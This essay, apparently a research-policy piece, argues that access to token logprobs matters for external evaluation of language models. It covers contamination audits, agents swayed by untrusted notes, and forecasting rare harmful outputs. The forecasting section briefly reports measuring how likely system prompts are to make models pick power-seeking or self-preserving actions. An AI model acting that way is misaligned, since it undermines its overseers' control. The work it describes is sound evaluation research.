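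Sampling can't replace token probabilities for measuring how likely a model is to write a particular sentence. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.3, the whole sentence has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and would appear about once in 29 billion runs. Where an API allows prefilling, the evaluator could supply the start of the sentence, sample only the next token, and repeat this at every position. At 100 runs per position, that takes 2,000 runs for one sentence and would still miss most tokens with a probability well below 1%. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't support prefilling, so evaluators can't use this method on it.

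Evaluators can still ask the model which sentence is better, but its answers measure something other than the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* found that measuring probabilities directly usually worked at least as well as asking questions, and that answers matched the probabilities less closely as the question became less like a direct measurement.

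Withholding token probabilities matters less when the possible answers are short. Katz had models rate items on scales such as 1 to 5 and calculated the surprisal (negative logprob) of each rating. The lowest point on the resulting curve is the model's preferred rating, and a flatter curve means more uncertainty. Without logprobs, an evaluator can still ask a model many times how much it would like to debug code and approximate the curve by counting how often it gives each rating, except for ratings it almost never gives.

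Scores for supplied text can also reveal influences too weak to change a model's answer. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents rely on information they shouldn't trust. For example, an agent asked to email a contract to Alice might see one address for her in a trusted directory and another in an untrusted note. The researchers scored the correct action with and without the conflicting information by adding up the log-odds of the action's tokens.

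Conflicting information lowered the score by an average of 2.08 when the prompt labeled its source trusted and by 1.10 when it labeled the source untrusted. For an action one token long, a drop of 1.10 would cut the odds to a third of their previous value. In a related test, changing the label from trusted to untrusted changed the agent's action in only 5.4% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the actions would therefore miss most of the effect.

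Liao and colleagues say that closed APIs allow only weaker substitutes, such as forced choices. When they tried one on two OpenAI models, it separated strong from weak influence for GPT-4o mini but not for GPT-4o. An evaluator could apply the same idea to preferences by checking whether a sentence praising poetry makes a model slightly less likely to choose debugging. Without token probabilities, the evaluator would need more than 2,000 runs in each condition to reliably detect a drop in the probability of that choice from 0.99 to 0.98.

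These scores would be less useful for a reasoning model, because thinking might lead the agent to reject the untrusted note or find a reason to accept it. Benchmarks scored by likelihood have the same limitation. Linguists have lost more, because they often want to study the probabilities themselves.

### Finding benchmark questions in training data

If a model saw a test's questions during training, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Evaluators call this contamination. The simplest way to detect it with logprobs is to check whether the model gives the test's text an unusually high probability, but this works poorly because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A better method, CoDeC, places other texts from the same dataset before the one being tested. This usually helps a model predict text it hasn't seen, but tends to make it worse at predicting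 text it has memorized.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for use without logprobs. Its method checks only whether the model's next token matches the real text, with and without the extra context. In one patent that a small model had seen in training, adding the context corrected 2 tokens and introduced 11 errors. In a newer patent, it corrected 10 tokens and introduced 1 error.

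Context changes the top token at only about 10% of positions, so the researchers save queries by testing places where the text and the context share wording. With 16 positions in each of 100 documents, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. They tested the method on 11 open models without chat training, whose training data is known. The AUROC is the chance that a dataset the model saw scores higher than one it didn't:

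| Method | Needs logprobs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob of the text | Yes | 0.585 |
| Average logprob of the least likely tokens | Yes | 0.599 |
| Logprob adjusted for how well the text compresses | Yes | 0.759 |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 0.952 |

The unseen texts were all newer than the seen ones, so the high scores may partly reflect differences in subject or style. Even so, the scores on these models were almost as high without logprobs as with them.

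The test gave unclear results on closed models. It needs prefilling so that the model continues the document instead of replying to it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefilling, but 93% of their outputs without context still sounded like an assistant's reply, and the right token appeared at only about 1% of positions. The results for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models were also unclear. Stronger models predict ordinary text so well that context changes few of their top tokens, but logprobs could still show a token's probability rising from 0.90 to 0.97.

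Logprobs might not have solved the problem for the strongest models either. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes research on how reinforcement learning from human feedback can erase the likelihood patterns these tests rely on. Lau and colleagues found less damage from two simpler kinds of chat training. Their AUROC stayed the same or rose for four of five models and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for the fifth.

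Evaluators can also look for models that recite a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a benchmark question and let them continue writing. After answering one programming problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems from the test in order. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the full question and its reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did this for 9.1% of the programming test.

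A long, exact recitation is more convincing evidence that a model saw a test than a high probability is, because it is very unlikely to happen by chance. But failing to recite a test is weak evidence that the model never saw it. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, a recitation test had an AUROC of only 0.732. Models trained to chat are also less likely to keep writing after they answer, so they may not recite a test they have seen.

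### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts before releasing it to users who will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the smaller set of prompts to predict harmful outputs in the larger one. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful output, even if that probability is tiny, rather than recording only whether it does. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts.

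In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives −6.1 for 10,000 prompts and −4.1 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1.7%. The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

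Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how likely various system prompts were to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action over a harmless one. Their forecasts of the highest of these probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Both experiments assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones, which might not be true if attackers adapt.

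With supplied-text scoring, evaluators can compute the probability of a particular harmful sentence in a single pass through the model. Without it, the researchers generated 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 when too few prompts produced anything harmful. For 10,000 prompts, that is at least a million outputs. At 300 output tokens each, they would cost more than $13,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. Evaluators could save money by stopping early on prompts that look safe, since only the riskiest ones affect the forecast.

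Sampling has the advantage of counting every wording of the harmful instructions, while a logprob covers only one. But 100 samples will rarely reveal a probability far below 1%. In the example above, they would detect neither of the two starting values, so the evaluator would have no trend to extend. Sampling can therefore replace logprobs when the riskiest prompts already produce harmful outputs fairly often, but not when such outputs are still extremely rare.

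For a reasoning model, even the developer would have to sample, so access to logprobs would not restore the one-pass method.

### Access for outside evaluators

Most of the researchers behind the forecasting study worked at Anthropic and could read Claude models' logprobs, which the company has never shown to customers. An outside evaluator can't repeat the work on those models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means, so it doesn't clearly require companies to provide logprobs.

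Evaluators who buy access through a reseller may not know which settings are in effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models took a graduate economics exam, OpenRouter accepted a temperature setting for an OpenAI reasoning model and returned a normal answer, but the setting had no effect. OpenAI's own API rejects such a request.

Companies have reasons to withhold logprobs, which can reveal facts about a model and help competitors copy it. But evaluators typically need far less data than copiers do. Hourly logprob tracking uses 8,760 output tokens a year, and a utility model built from 12,500 pairs needs 25,000 one-letter answers. Copying a model by distillation usually takes large amounts of long, useful text. Companies therefore have a strong case for refusing unlimited public access to logprobs, but a much weaker one for refusing small amounts to people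 they have identified.

Vetted access would fit this difference best. A company could give approved evaluators logprobs for both output and supplied text, with limits on volume and a contract that forbids training on the results. Limits on public accounts would be less effective, because a copier can open many of them. The main drawbacks of vetted access are that the company chooses its own evaluators and could give them a different model from the one the public uses. Evaluators could check for a complete substitution with a fingerprint test like that of Miao and colleagues, but they might miss smaller differences.

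Companies could also round the logprobs. In the choice between debugging and a poem, rounding to one decimal place gives −0.2 and −2.2, and debugging's share is still 0.88. Rounding probabilities instead could hide differences between unlikely answers. If the poem's probability is 0.001 in one model and 0.00001 in another, both round to zero percent, while the rounded logprobs are −6.9 and −11.5. Rounding logprobs would make it harder to extract a model's last layer, which requires precise values, but would do little against distillation, because someone copying the model would still learn roughly how likely each alternative was.

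A company could instead return probabilities only for answers the evaluator lists in advance, as OpenAI's Decisions API does for GPT-6 Luna. This would work for forced choices and rating scales, and it would give people trying to copy the model much less information than a probability for every token of a long reply. It wouldn't help with minimal pairs or contamination tests. With a reasoning model, the company would also have to average the probabilities over many runs.

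For longer texts, a company could return only a total score for each sentence, which would be enough for minimal pairs and forecasts. However, a user could recover the last word's logprob by scoring the sentence with and without that word and subtracting, so this option would also need a limit on queries.

Evaluators may not need token probabilities to detect silent changes to a model if companies are willing to prove which model they are running. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify this without revealing the weights. Mathematical proofs could also do this, but according to Chauvin and colleagues, they take several minutes to generate even for a model with 13 billion parameters. Secure hardware is much faster, though it works only if the provider agrees to install it.
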